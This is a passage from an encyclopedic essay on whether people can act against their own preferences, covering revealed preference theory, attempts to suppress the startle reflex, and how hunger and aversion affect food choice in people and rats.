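# Acting against one's own preferences: what agents say they want, what they do, and what overrides their decisions

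## How preferences are read from choices, and the problem this raises

People often say they prefer one thing and then do another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study this gap and disagree about how to interpret it, partly because they disagree about what a preference is. For many economists, a preference is a summary of what a person chooses. Philosophers more often mean a state of mind in which a person rates one thing above another, whether or not they act on it. Whether people can act against their own preferences depends on which meaning we use.

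A woman tells her friends on Sunday that she wants to stay off cigarettes. On Tuesday evening, outside a bar, she lights one. Nobody forced her, and she knew what it was. Perhaps she preferred smoking all along, and said otherwise to please her friends or because she misjudged herself. Perhaps she meant it on Sunday but had changed her mind by Tuesday. Or perhaps she still preferred to stay off cigarettes when she lit it, and something moved her to smoke anyway. All three explanations fit what her friends saw on Tuesday, but the difference matters to them. Hiding her cigarettes is meddling if she prefers to smoke, but it may be what she wants if she is acting against a preference she still holds. One influential definition of preference, however, rules out the third explanation whatever the evidence.

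### Samuelson's proposal

The definition came out of a long effort to make economics rely less on guesses about people's minds. According to *The Road to Rationalization*, by the economist D. Wade Hands, the theory of consumer choice that began in the 1870s treated utility as an amount of felt pleasure or pain. Nobody could measure that amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto concluded that social scientists should keep to comparisons, saying for example that a person ranks tea above coffee, but not by how much. By the 1930s many economists had stopped using amounts, but they still supposed that people had rankings in their minds and acted on them.

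At the start of a 1938 paper, the American economist Paul Samuelson observed that economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves. He questioned why they should still trust introspection about the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another. He proposed to "start anew" and define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. This approach is appealing because we can observe a person buying tea but not their preference for it.

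The formal tool is a *choice function*. The woman's alternatives for a ten-minute break might be to smoke, refrain, or drink a coffee. Any subset of these alternatives is a menu. The choice function *C* takes a menu *B* and returns *C*(*B*), the items she would choose from it. Everything it returns must be on the menu, and it must return at least one item from any non-empty menu. It can return several items if she has not ruled them out.

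Preferences then follow from choices by definition:

- *X* is at least as good as *Y* (written *X* ≽ *Y*) if she chooses *X* from some menu that also contains *Y*.
- She strictly prefers *X* to *Y* (*X* ≻ *Y*) if *X* ≽ *Y* holds and *Y* ≽ *X* does not.
- She is indifferent between them (*X* ~ *Y*) if both *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *X* hold.

These definitions produce comparisons from any pattern of choices, even a chaotic one, so the theory needs a test of consistency. The best known is the *Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*. If she chooses *X* from a menu that also contains *Y*, she must also choose *X* whenever she chooses *Y* from a menu containing *X*. In symbols, if *X*, *Y* ∈ *A* and *X* ∈ *C*(*A*), then for every menu *B* containing *X*, *Y* ∈ *C*(*B*) implies *X* ∈ *C*(*B*). She would break the axiom if her only choice was to smoke when the menu was {smoke, refrain} and to refrain when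 it was {smoke, refrain, coffee}, since adding coffee should not reverse her ranking of the other two.

The axiom is stronger than it looks, because a person's choices satisfy it if and only if they always choose the top option on a menu according to a single ranking that holds across all menus. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state this standard result in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. Samuelson's idea has since grown into a family of theories that differ sharply, as Hands (2014) stresses in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, but all of them build on this kind of consistency.

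### Two options, two occasions

Now put the woman in front of the smallest possible menu, {smoke, refrain}, once on Monday and once on Tuesday.

Suppose an observer sees only that she lights a cigarette on Monday. Then *C*({smoke, refrain}) = {smoke}, so smoking is at least as good as refraining. Nothing she has done supports the reverse, so she strictly prefers to smoke. This inference ignores what she told her friends on Sunday. An economist could treat that statement as another piece of behaviour, an option the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, but it would show only that she preferred telling her friends she wanted to quit to keeping quiet. Her single choice between smoking and refraining would still reveal the opposite of the preference she stated.

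Suppose instead that she refrains on Monday and smokes on Tuesday. If one choice function has to cover both days, it can return both items, *C*({smoke, refrain}) = {smoke, refrain}. By the definitions above, she is then indifferent between smoking and refraining, and her choices satisfy the Weak Axiom, even though indifference is a strange description of someone who struggled not to smoke on Monday.

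If she firmly ruled out the other option each day, indifference can't explain her choices. A single choice function cannot give both Monday's {refrain} and Tuesday's {smoke} for the same menu, and if we apply the axiom across the two days, she breaks it. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) explains that a revealed preference theorist must conclude that a person who reverses a choice like this either is inconsistent or has changing preferences. If her preferences changed, she followed Monday's ranking on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. If she is inconsistent, she has no ranking for the theorist to write down, so there is none for her to act against.

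Choosing between these verdicts is hard in practice. Sen points out that when choices are made at different times, inconsistency is difficult to distinguish from a change of taste. He adds that because people like variety, a single choice may not be the right unit to analyze. Someone who eats fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday may just want a varied week, in which case it would make more sense to rank whole weeks of dinners.

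The choice between these verdicts hardly matters here, though, because none of them implies that she acted against a preference. In general, no one can act against a preference in the revealed sense. Suppose a person strictly prefers *Y* to *X* in this sense, but chooses *X* from a menu that contains *Y*. By definition, that choice makes *X* at least as good as *Y*. But a strict preference for *Y* over *X* requires that *X* is *not* at least as good as *Y*, which is a contradiction. The proof uses only the definitions, not the Weak Axiom, so it covers erratic choosers as well as consistent ones, and no experiment could provide evidence for or against its conclusion.

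Sen was arguing against the claim that everybody is selfish. In what he calls "this enchanted world of definitions", where utility is just a number attached to revealed preference, the egoist, the altruist and the political militant all maximise their own utility, provided they are consistent. By the same definition, a smoker who wishes she did not smoke is getting what she prefers, as long as she smokes regularly.

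### Why consistency is the wrong test

Sen also objects that the theory is circular, because it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. It says that a person smokes because she prefers to, but the only evidence that she prefers to is that she smokes. He grants Samuelson that the theory still has content, since people could refute it by choosing inconsistently. But consistency is a poor guide to whether a person is acting against her preferences, since she can do so consistently and can also choose inconsistently without doing so.

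People can break the Weak Axiom while doing exactly what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds only an apple, she takes nothing. When it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices violate the axiom, and the simple rule above implies that she is indifferent between an apple and no apple. That is wrong, because she wants an apple but would rather not take the last piece of fruit. In another of its examples, a visitor happily stays for tea, but leaves in a hurry on the next visit when the host offers tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer.

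A defender of the theory can repair both cases by describing the options more finely. If "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one of two" are different options, the inconsistency disappears. But "a cigarette at home on Monday" and "a cigarette outside a bar on Tuesday" can also be called different options, and with enough freedom to redescribe, no pair of choices would ever conflict. Some judgement about what the person cares about has to limit the redescribing, and a record of her choices does not supply that judgement.

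A person can also choose with perfect consistency and still do the opposite of what they prefer. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone with clear desires, which an "ultimate happiness measure" could quantify, who always picks the option that scores lowest. The cause might be a mental problem or a badly chosen rule of thumb. These choices satisfy the Weak Axiom because the reverse of the person's own ranking fits them all.

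The example is extreme, and Samuelson could fairly reply that nobody has an ultimate measure of happiness. But ordinary cases have the same structure. A woman who smokes twenty cigarettes every day, and wishes each time that she were not doing it, chooses consistently. If the third account of her behaviour is true, no one could tell from her choices alone.

Rubinstein and Salant call the ranking that fits a person's choices the person's *behavioral* preferences, and the person's attitude towards the options their *mental* preferences. On their account, standard economics assumes that a person sees the options as they are, that the person's choices fit some ranking, and that this ranking is identical to the mental one. The claim that somebody acts against a preference denies only the last assumption. If the two rankings can differ, it matters which one economists use when they say that a policy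 makes people better off. The same question bears on any theory that equates a good life with satisfied preferences.

### Preference as an evaluation

Most economists never followed Samuelson all the way, and he may have changed his own mind later. Some hold the line. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that standard economics "does not address mental processes", and on their view preferences describe patterns of choice and do not cause them. Their opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalists, answer that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so that neither could be the other. (Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman and Johanna Thoma still dispute which notion economists need.)

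The mentalists have at least two good arguments. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student picks a degree for what she thinks it will lead to, and if she had different beliefs about the job market, she might pick another degree while wanting the same things from life. Her choice therefore reveals her preferences only to someone who already knows her beliefs. The second is that people have preferences between outcomes that nobody gets to choose between. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both like it best when both pick *a*, second best when both pick *b*, and least when their picks differ. Neither player can choose between "both *a*" and "both *b*", because each controls only their own pick. Yet both players prefer "both *a*", and that preference is the reason for calling it the better result.

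These arguments support a working definition of a *preference* as an agent's evaluation of one option as better than another. A choice is usually good evidence of a preference, but it is not the preference itself. The woman outside the bar may well like the taste of cigarettes and still prefer, all things considered, to stay off them. When we ask whether she acted against her preference, we mean this overall preference.

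This definition separates preferences from choices, which makes preferences harder to observe, the problem that worried Samuelson. Anyone can defend a flattering self-description by insisting that every act that contradicts it went against their real preference. Used that way, the concept is no easier to refute than the one it replaced. So a claim that someone acted against a preference needs some evidence, apart from the act itself, that they had the preference at the time.

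What the woman told her friends is some evidence of this kind. It is her *stated preference*, meaning what an agent says it prefers when asked. It carries weight as a report on her own mind, since she has access to it that others lack, but she may be mistaken or insincere. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking that an observer constructs from her choices. When the two disagree, one possible explanation is an *override*, a process that produces behaviour contrary to a preference the agent still holds at that moment. A person who has simply changed her mind is not a case of override, because she no longer holds the earlier preference.

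*Akrasia*, a Greek word often translated as "weakness of will", means intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Socrates denied that it ever happens, and philosophers have argued about it since. If the woman thinks "I would do better not to" and deliberately strikes the match, that is akrasia. Override is broader, because the behaviour need not be intentional. A man who has resolved to keep still may jump at a loud bang without deciding to. A choice function describes what a deliberating agent would pick from a menu, so his jump is not a choice, and the theory of revealed preference does not cover it. On the evaluative definition, his jump went against his preference to keep still.

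## The startle reflex and attempts to suppress it

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin recalled putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder, a venomous snake, at the Zoological Gardens. He had firmly resolved not to flinch if it struck. When it did, he "jumped a yard or two backwards with astonishing rapidity", even though he knew the glass would protect him.

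The woman outside the bar had two days to change her mind about smoking. Darwin had resolved to keep still when the snake struck, and it struck too fast for him to change his mind. It is also hard to believe that he had wanted to jump all along, since he put his face to the glass intending to keep it there. The natural explanation is that he still preferred not to move when he jumped, but revealed preference theory rules this out.

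### How a noise moves the body

Most laboratory work on startle uses noises, which experimenters can time precisely. The noise has to begin abruptly. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, experimenters typically use sounds that reach full volume in less than 10 milliseconds. A sound of only 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation, can trigger the reflex if it starts almost instantly, while a far louder sound that builds slowly may not even cause a blink.

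The startle pathway from ear to muscle is short, and *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment* gives its timing in rats. A sudden sound activates hair cells in the inner ear, and nerve fibres carry the signal to the cochlear root neurons, the first relay in the brainstem. These fire about 2.2 milliseconds after the sound. They excite unusually large neurons in the pons, further along the brainstem, and these fire at about 5.2 milliseconds. The neurons in the pons drive motor neurons in the spinal cord, and the muscles respond 6 to 10 milliseconds after the sound began. The signal doesn't need to pass through the cerebral cortex, which deliberation depends on.

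In people, as in rats, the startle reflex seems to start in the brainstem. The eyes blink first. Some physiologists count this blink as a separate reflex, partly because it persists after many repetitions, when the rest of the startle has faded. Then the sternocleidomastoid, a muscle that runs down the side of the neck, contracts. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* reports that it did so after 58 milliseconds on average in 53 people, with a range of 40 to 136. From there the contraction spreads up to the face and jaw and down to the trunk and limbs. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence* (2026), it reached the neck after 59 milliseconds, the shoulder after 71 and the upper arm after 76. Opposing muscles tighten together, so the body stiffens, and this early response ends within about 400 milliseconds.

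Deliberate movements start later than a startle. In *Does the StartReact Effect Apply to First-Trial Reactive Movements?*, people reacted with an ankle movement on trials that included a startling sound. Their neck muscles contracted after 64 to 68 milliseconds, while the ankle muscle took about 152 milliseconds on the first such trial and 122 on later ones. Part of the gap comes from the longer route to the leg, but these people already knew which movement to make, and deciding whether to move would have taken them longer. Nobody can hear a bang and decide against startling in time, so a preference for keeping still can only affect the reflex through something already in place when the noise arrives.

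Darwin's jump went beyond this reflex. He was reacting mainly to something he saw, and stiffening for less than half a second would not carry him a yard backwards. Another defensive movement must have followed, also too fast for him to stop. Darwin considered the closing of the eyelids when something touches the eye a true reflex, but he called the wink at an approaching blow a habit, because the stimulus travels "through the mind". He thought people could prevent the backward jerk of the head and body that comes with such a wink if they did not imagine the danger as imminent, but that knowing by reason that they were safe was not enough.

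### Trying not to startle

A century later, Ekman, Friesen and Simons (1985) tested whether people could keep a resolution like Darwin's. In *Is the Startle Reaction an Emotion?*, they startled participants with a blank pistol and measured the movements of their facial muscles. Participants knew when the shot would come in one condition but not in another. The researchers also asked them to suppress the startle, and to fake one when there was no shot. Knowing when to expect the shot weakened the reaction, but participants could not suppress it entirely. Their fakes could look roughly right but started too late, because deciding to move takes time that the reflex does not need.

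In *Meditation and the Startle Response* (2012), Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and Matthieu Ricard tested whether someone with decades of mental training could suppress the startle reflex where ordinary people fail. Their only meditator was Ricard, a Buddhist monk with about forty years of practice. They played him a 115-decibel burst of noise, lasting a tenth of a second, through loudspeakers hidden behind his head. He heard it six times in each of four situations: without warning, while distracting himself, while concentrating on a single object, and while practising *open presence*, which means attending to whatever arises without selecting or resisting any of it. The researchers compared his responses with those of twelve men of similar age.

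Ricard reacted least during open presence meditation. His face moved less than when he was not meditating, and less than the other men's faces did. His responses were also smaller in both kinds of meditation than when he was distracted, so distraction alone does not explain the result.

The blog post *Stifling the startle reflex (almost)* (2012), drawing on the journalist Tom Bartlett, explains that the monk's facial muscles did react, although some popular accounts say he suppressed his startle completely. The experiment was published about ten years after it took place, and in the meantime Ekman had remarked that he could not see Ricard startle. The experiment is good evidence that one very unusual person could greatly reduce his startle. It does not show how many others could learn to do so, or whether forty years of meditation gave him the ability. Ricard also helped write the paper and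 knew what result everyone hoped for.

A larger study found no such effect on the first startle. Antonova, Chadwick and Kumari (2015), in *More Meditation, Less Habituation?*, compared twelve people who had never meditated with two groups of twelve experienced meditators. The moderate group averaged about 5,900 hours of practice and the intensive group about 11,300. Each person heard 36 bursts of noise while electrodes below the right eye recorded the strength of the blink. For each person the researchers then fitted a line:

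√(blink strength) = *a* + *b* × log(trial number)

Here *a* is the size of the response to the first noise, and *b* is the rate at which the response changes as the noises repeat. A negative *b* means the person is getting used to the noises, which psychologists call *habituation*.

The groups' initial responses were almost the same: 27.2 for the non-meditators, 28.5 for the moderate group and 29.3 for the intensive group. The average *b* was −2.49 for the non-meditators and −3.19 for the moderate group, but only −1.39 for the intensive group. The intensive group's startle therefore began at an ordinary size and shrank less with repetition. The monk's result was similar in that his responses in open presence, though small, did not shrink over the six repetitions. This may be because meditators who attend freshly to every noise never learn to ignore it.

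This does not refute the result from the monk. Groups of twelve could easily miss a modest reduction, and none of these meditators had Ricard's experience. More importantly, Antonova and colleagues told everyone not to suppress their blinks, so they were testing whether meditation changes the reflex when people leave it alone, whereas Darwin wanted to know whether he could suppress it.

### What changes the size of a startle

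Knowing exactly when the snake would strike might have helped Darwin, but the evidence on foreknowledge appears to conflict. *Foreknowledge of an impending startling stimulus* (Drummond, Leguerrier and Carlsen, 2016) found that knowing a startling sound was coming did not change how often people startled. *Attentional factors in the elicitation and inhibition of the startle reflex* (Hoffman, 1995) reported that people startle less strongly when they know the kind of stimulus or its timing. Both can be right, because one measured how often people startle and the other how strongly. The blank pistol experiment fits this reading, since participants who expected the shot still startled, but less strongly. Participants in the 2016 study were also doing a reaction-time task, and people who are ready to move get used to startling sounds more slowly.

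Hoffman also found that people could deliberately influence the reflex by directing their attention. A faint signal just before a startling one normally weakens the response. He flashed a light somewhere in people's field of view shortly before tapping them between the eyebrows to make them blink. They could change how much the flash weakened the blink by choosing where to direct their attention, without moving their eyes. This let them prepare for a smaller blink, though they could not stop it once they had been tapped.

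For most people, hearing a startling sound repeatedly suppresses the reflex better than resolving not to react. In the 2026 measurements described above, the sound made the neck muscle contract on 56 per cent of trials in the first block but only 13 per cent in the fourth, so a loud noise does not always make a person jump. Someone who wants to stop jumping at a particular noise could choose in advance to hear it many times, and their preference would then change the reflex through that choice.

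Fear, by contrast, strengthens the startle reflex. In one experiment, nine volunteers heard sudden noises both while waiting for an electric shock and while they knew none was coming. They blinked harder and sooner while waiting for the shock. This difference appeared before anyone had received a shock, so the expectation alone was enough. This is a problem for someone trying not to flinch, because the situations in which it matters most are often frightening. Dreading failure on the test may even make a person flinch more, though the experiment did not examine that.

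These influences all set the strength of the response before the noise arrives. Darwin similarly quoted the French physiologist Claude Bernard as saying that the brain tends to hinder reflex movements and limit their force and extent. A preference can contribute to that restraint only before the signal is on its way to the neck.

### The seconds after the flinch

Once the reflex is over, a startled person can choose again, but may choose badly. The US military relies on this when it uses flashbang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. In *Analysis of the Startle Response to Flashbang Grenades* (2018), Madhavan and Srinivasan call startle the fastest known generalised motor reaction and link the surprise of a flashbang to psychological distress as well as the bodily reaction. In laboratory research described in *The startle response in psychophysiological research*, Deuter found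 that startling noises also changed people's intentional eye movements during a test of visual attention.

The example of pilots shows why it helps to distinguish these effects. If a loud bang goes off in the cockpit just before landing, the pilot's shoulders jerk, but the jerk is over within half a second. The pilot's actions over the next ten seconds matter far more. In a flight simulator study, Wayne Martin and colleagues (2016) surprised airline pilots with a fire alarm and a bang as they came in to land. Some pilots were slow to break off the landing, while others coped normally.

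A slow or mistaken response of this kind is a different sort of failure from the flinch. The bang does not change how much the pilot wants to land safely. If they misread their instruments and pull the nose up too far, they are acting on a false belief about what will keep the aircraft safe, not against their preference. It would be override if the pilot knew what to do, preferred to do it, and was moved to do something else. Fear can have that effect on deliberate action, but that is a separate matter from startle. A cockpit recording would show a bad manoeuvre in either case, so an investigator would have to find out what the pilot believed at the time.

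### Is a flinch something a person does?

There is a serious objection to treating the flinch itself as a case of override. Preferences guide people when they choose among options, the objector argues, and Darwin did not choose to jump. On this view, the jump happened to him, as a kick happens to a patient whose knee is tapped, and was not something he did, like raising an arm. It was therefore no more contrary to his preferences than a fall on an icy pavement would have been. The objector adds that if the jump counted as acting against one's preferences, every hiccup would count too.

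The experiments support much of this. A faked startle and a real one involve similar movements, but only the fake comes from a decision, and it can be identified by its delay. A movement can also look purposeful without coming from a decision. Darwin describes an experiment on a headless frog. When someone puts a drop of acid on its thigh, the frog wipes the drop away with the foot of the same leg. If that foot is missing, the frog tries without success and then uses the other one. The frog has no brain with which to form a preference, though an onlooker might well say that it preferred to be rid of the acid.

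Another of Darwin's stories also supports the objection. Twelve young men told him that snuff always made them sneeze, and he bet them that this time it would not. They wanted so much to win that none of them sneezed, and they all had to pay him. It would be odd to say that they acted against their preference for sneezing, because they tried to sneeze and failed. A mismatch between what people want and what their bodies do is evidently not enough to count as acting against a preference.

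The reply is that Darwin preferred not to flinch, tried not to, and failed. People can have preferences about things they cannot choose. In Rubinstein and Salant's game, both players prefer the outcome in which both pick *a*, though neither can choose it alone. Likewise, Darwin could prefer keeping still to jumping even if jumping was not up to him when the snake struck. We need that preference to explain why he braced himself at the glass and counted the jump as a failure.

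As it stands, though, this reply would also count slipping on ice as an override, since a man who slips preferred to stay upright and tried to. The flinch is different because Darwin's own nervous system moved his muscles while he was trying to keep them still, whereas ice and gravity bring the man down. Darwin's state of mind also affected the movement, since fear strengthens a startle and attention can weaken it. That is enough to make the flinch behaviour, and override, as defined in the previous section, requires behaviour but not an action. By the same test, the young men's failure to sneeze at the snuff was not an override, because it was an absence of behaviour. Hiccups do pass the test, and I see no problem with counting them as overrides if the person was trying to suppress them.

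Some movements fall between a reflex and an action. When someone has prepared a movement and is waiting for the signal to make it, a startling sound can release it early and involuntarily. *Advance knowledge of upcoming startle stimulus does not inhibit the startle reflex* describes this as the StartReact effect. For example, a sprinter on the blocks might set off when something bangs in the stands. She did not decide to go at that moment, and she very much preferred not to make a false start. But her intention shaped every part of the movement except its timing, so it is hard to treat the movement as something that merely happened to her.

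The objection would also lose some force if startle were an emotion, because an emotion may involve an evaluation of its own. Darwin's jump might then express an assessment that he was in danger, in conflict with his judgement that he was safe. Ekman and colleagues concluded from the blank pistol experiment that startle is a reflex and not an emotion. Robinson (1995) disagrees in *Startle*, placing it on the spectrum of emotional responses. Startle's link with fear supports her view, but the acoustic reflex depends heavily on how abruptly a sound begins, and an abrupt sound may be harmless while a slowly swelling one is dangerous. Even if the reflex registers danger in some crude way, it does not involve comparing jumping with keeping still and finding jumping better, so there is no second preference for the jump to satisfy.

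Darwin really did prefer to keep still, but he jumped anyway. He did not, strictly speaking, act against his preference, because the jump was not intentional. For the same reason, it was not akrasia, and it would be unfair to call him weak-willed. Nor could an observer infer from the jump how he ranked his options.

That preference can matter a great deal to other people. A patient having an eye operation wants to keep the eye open but will blink if something touches it, so the surgeon holds the lids apart with a small clamp. The clamp keeps the eye open, which the patient wants to do but cannot, though an observer who counted every blink as a choice would have to conclude that the surgeon was thwarting the patient.

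## Hunger and the choice of food

Darwin jumped before he could decide whether to, but hunger builds over hours, and a hungry person can still compare options, remember a diet and deliberately reach for the biscuits. Hunger is also usually a good reason to eat. So if a man on a diet eats the biscuits, hunger may have overridden his preference, or it may have changed it.

### Visceral factors

The economist George Loewenstein argued that hunger and preference are different kinds of thing. In *Out of Control* (1996), he grouped hunger with thirst, sexual desire, pain, strong emotion and drug craving as *visceral factors*. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how desirable other things seem. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

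Loewenstein thinks economists would miss important differences if they treated hunger as just another change of taste. A person is obviously better off full than hungry, other things being equal, but it is strange to ask whether they would be better off liking jazz instead of opera. Hunger also comes and goes within hours, depending on when someone last ate and what food is nearby, while tastes usually change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the change lasts. Loewenstein also thinks the two depend on different brain mechanisms. Chemical states produce hunger, while tastes are stored information about what is worth having. The two do affect each other. For example, someone who loves barbecued chicken will get hungry when they smell it.

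If hunger is not a taste, the man with the biscuits can have the same tastes before, during and after eating them. Loewenstein describes the conflict formally. Let *x* be a food and *α* the man's level of hunger. His behaviour implies a value for the food, *v*(*x*, *α*), which shows in what he will give up to get it. He also has his own view of what the food is worth to him at that level of hunger, the desired value *v*ᵈ(*x*, *α*). Now take a moment when he is hungrier, so that *α*′ > *α*, and a food *x*′ that he considers exactly as worthwhile then as *x* was before. Loewenstein proposes that:

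if *v*ᵈ(*x*′, *α*′) = *v*ᵈ(*x*, *α*), then *v*(*x*′, *α*′) > *v*(*x*, *α*)

Suppose the man thinks a large sandwich is worth £4 to him when he is slightly hungry, and a small one is worth £4 when he is ravenous. According to the formula, he will pay more for the small one. The desired value, which is what he thinks he ought to pay, already allows for hunger, because a ravenous man may sensibly think food is worth more to him. Only the excess over that value is a sign that something has gone wrong. This excess is hard to measure, because an observer can see what he pays but has to ask him what he thinks he ought to pay. Loewenstein calls his propositions tentative.

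He argues that attention narrows as hunger grows. People care more about food and less about other goods, until they will give up almost anything for a little food. They also put the present ahead of the future, but only where food is concerned. A hungry person may take a small meal now over a better one tomorrow, yet choose between money today and money next month just as a full person would. Hunger also makes people more selfish, which is why interrogators can get prisoners to betray their friends by keeping them hungry.

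How much this matters depends on intensity, which Loewenstein illustrates with sleepiness. Someone who is a little sleepy may reasonably leave work early. Someone much sleepier stays in bed after resolving to get up, and may have put the alarm clock across the room the night before because they expected this. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has not decided to. In Loewenstein's view, people call their own behaviour irrational only in the middle of this range, where they still make decisions but can see that the decisions are bad.

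Hunger fits the first two stages well. An early lunch is an example of the first, and an abandoned diet is an example of the second. Cases of people eating the way a driver nods off are harder to find. The nearest in Loewenstein's paper is a patient described by the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who had gained more than a hundred pounds in the years since her brain surgery. An examiner asked her at lunchtime whether she was hungry, and she said no. She did not want a juicy steak either. She agreed to a piece of chocolate, but did not pursue it when none appeared. A few minutes later the doors of the common room opened and she saw the other patients eating. She ran to the table, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. The examiner called her back at once and repeated the questions, and she gave the same answers.

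Loewenstein takes this as evidence that visceral factors can make people act without a conscious decision. But this was one woman with brain damage, and she reported no hunger, so whatever made her go to the table lacked the unpleasant feeling that usually marks a visceral factor. She may also have had no preference against eating, since people can turn down a steak without wanting to avoid food. Still, the sight of lunch affected her in a way that talk of steak and chocolate did not.

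### Why rats work for food they will not eat

Rats can't say what they want to eat, but psychologists have found a similar split between two actions a rat takes to get food. In a typical experiment, the rat presses a lever to send food into a tray behind a flap, then has to walk to the tray and push the flap open.

The psychologist Bernard Balleine (1992) tested how a rat's actions change when it stops being hungry. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes his method. He first gave half of his rats some food pellets while they were full. Then he made all the rats hungry and trained them to press a lever for the same pellets. After the last training session, he let half of each group eat as much as they liked and kept the others hungry. Finally, he gave them the lever again, but pressing it no longer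 delivered pellets. This is called a test *in extinction*, and it prevents the rats from learning anything new about the food during the test.

Full rats pressed less than hungry ones if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Rats that had only ever eaten the pellets while hungry kept pressing as much as if they were still hungry.

The results for the flap differed from those for the lever. According to a later review by Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson, quoted in the essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, full rats that had never eaten the pellets while full pressed the lever often but did not go into the tray. Rats that had learned to press while full pressed slowly when Balleine tested them hungry, but entered the tray often. The change in hunger altered the rats' approach to the tray at once, while their lever pressing took longer to change.

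Lopez and colleagues found the same lag in lever pressing with thirst. They trained thirsty rats to press for a flavoured drink, then let some of them have all the water they wanted. Of these, rats that had already tried the drink when not thirsty pressed only 40 per cent as often as in their last training session, while those that had tried it only when thirsty pressed 107 per cent as often. Each group had only eight rats, but *motivational control after extended instrumental training* later replicated Balleine's original result with food, and found that the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

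Balleine and Dickinson call the missing step *incentive learning*. On their account, a rat presses a lever based on a stored estimate of how good the food is, and a change in hunger does not revise that estimate. The rat has to eat the food at its new level of hunger to learn what the food is worth to it in that state.

They had already found something similar with aversion. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises their 1991 experiments, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. An injection of lithium chloride then made them sick, either immediately, which gives rats an aversion to what they have just drunk, or after a delay, which does not. Before the test, some rats tasted the sugar again and others had only water. Among the rats injected immediately,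 only those that had tasted the sugar again pressed the lever less. The others kept pressing for a drink they would have found disgusting. Yet both groups entered the tray less.

Another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, got results that seemed to contradict this. His rats could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, and a single bout of sickness after one of the foods made them work less for it, even though they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues noticed that his apparatus had no flap, so the lever or chain was the last thing a rat operated before reaching the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the sugar was paired with sickness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. If they tasted the sugar again before the test, they did less of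 the first action as well. So an aversion immediately reduces actions close to the food, but it reduces earlier ones only after the rat tastes the food again.

*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes an experiment that the same idea may explain. A small stick came out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a device squirted unpleasantly salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon avoided the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe appetite for salt, which these rats had never felt before. Almost at once the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it, without first learning that salt was now good. The stick had always come just before the salt, whereas a rat that presses a lever still has to walk to the tray and open the flap.

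*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of course notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, argues from the experiments on hunger and aversion that preferences, which all kinds of learning can shape, are a separate system from *primary motivational states* such as hunger, thirst and disgust, which are tied to biological needs. On this view, hunger affects preferences only indirectly, if at all, so an animal can hunger for a food it does not desire, or desire a food it is averse to.

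Balleine and colleagues also consider a simpler account that could explain the rats' behaviour without two systems. In this account, the rat links the earlier action only to the fainter features of the food, and sickness spoils these less than the obvious ones until the rat tastes the food again. But they also report evidence for two separate processes. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, abolished the influence of food signals on rats' work but left them sensitive to a fall in the food's value. Damage to a neighbouring part did the reverse, which is hard to explain with a single process. The lecture slides *Motivational States* quote a 1991 suggestion by Balleine and Dickinson that signals associated with food control a rat's approach to the tray, while its knowledge of what the lever produces controls its pressing.

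### Dickinson's watermelon

Dickinson had been through something similar. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon for the first time, drank too much red wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and walked back to the stall, but his appetite faded when he saw the red slices. He managed a bite, found he had an aversion to watermelon, and never ate it again.

*Preference vs Aversion* presents this as a puzzle. If he was not already averse to watermelon, it is hard to see how one bite of a perfectly good slice could have put him off it for life, but if he was, it is unclear why he set out to buy some. Distinguishing preference from aversion gives an answer. He woke with an aversion, but it did not affect his preference until he was close to the fruit, just as the sick rats kept pressing a lever for sugar that they were reluctant to collect. His walk alone would have suggested to an observer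 that he liked watermelon, which his face at the stall contradicted.

Dickinson was acting on his preference when he walked to the stall, because he wanted watermelon, but he was wrong about how it would taste to him. The rats at the lever are also acting on their preferences, if it makes sense to credit them with any at all, and they too are relying on an out-of-date estimate. Dickinson's conflict came after he saw the slices and before he bit into one, when he presumably still thought that watermelon would refresh him but his aversion was already holding him back. If he had turned round and left, that would have been a good candidate for an override. Instead he made himself take a bite, so he acted on his preference despite his aversion. Once he had tasted the watermelon, he no longer wanted it, so the conflict ended.

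People often know that an aversion is mistaken and still have it. Someone who gets a stomach virus after eating mussels may be unable to eat them again for years, even after a doctor assures them that the mussels were fine. If a visceral state can persist when a person knows better, it may also be able to override their considered view.

### Fruit or chocolate, a week ahead

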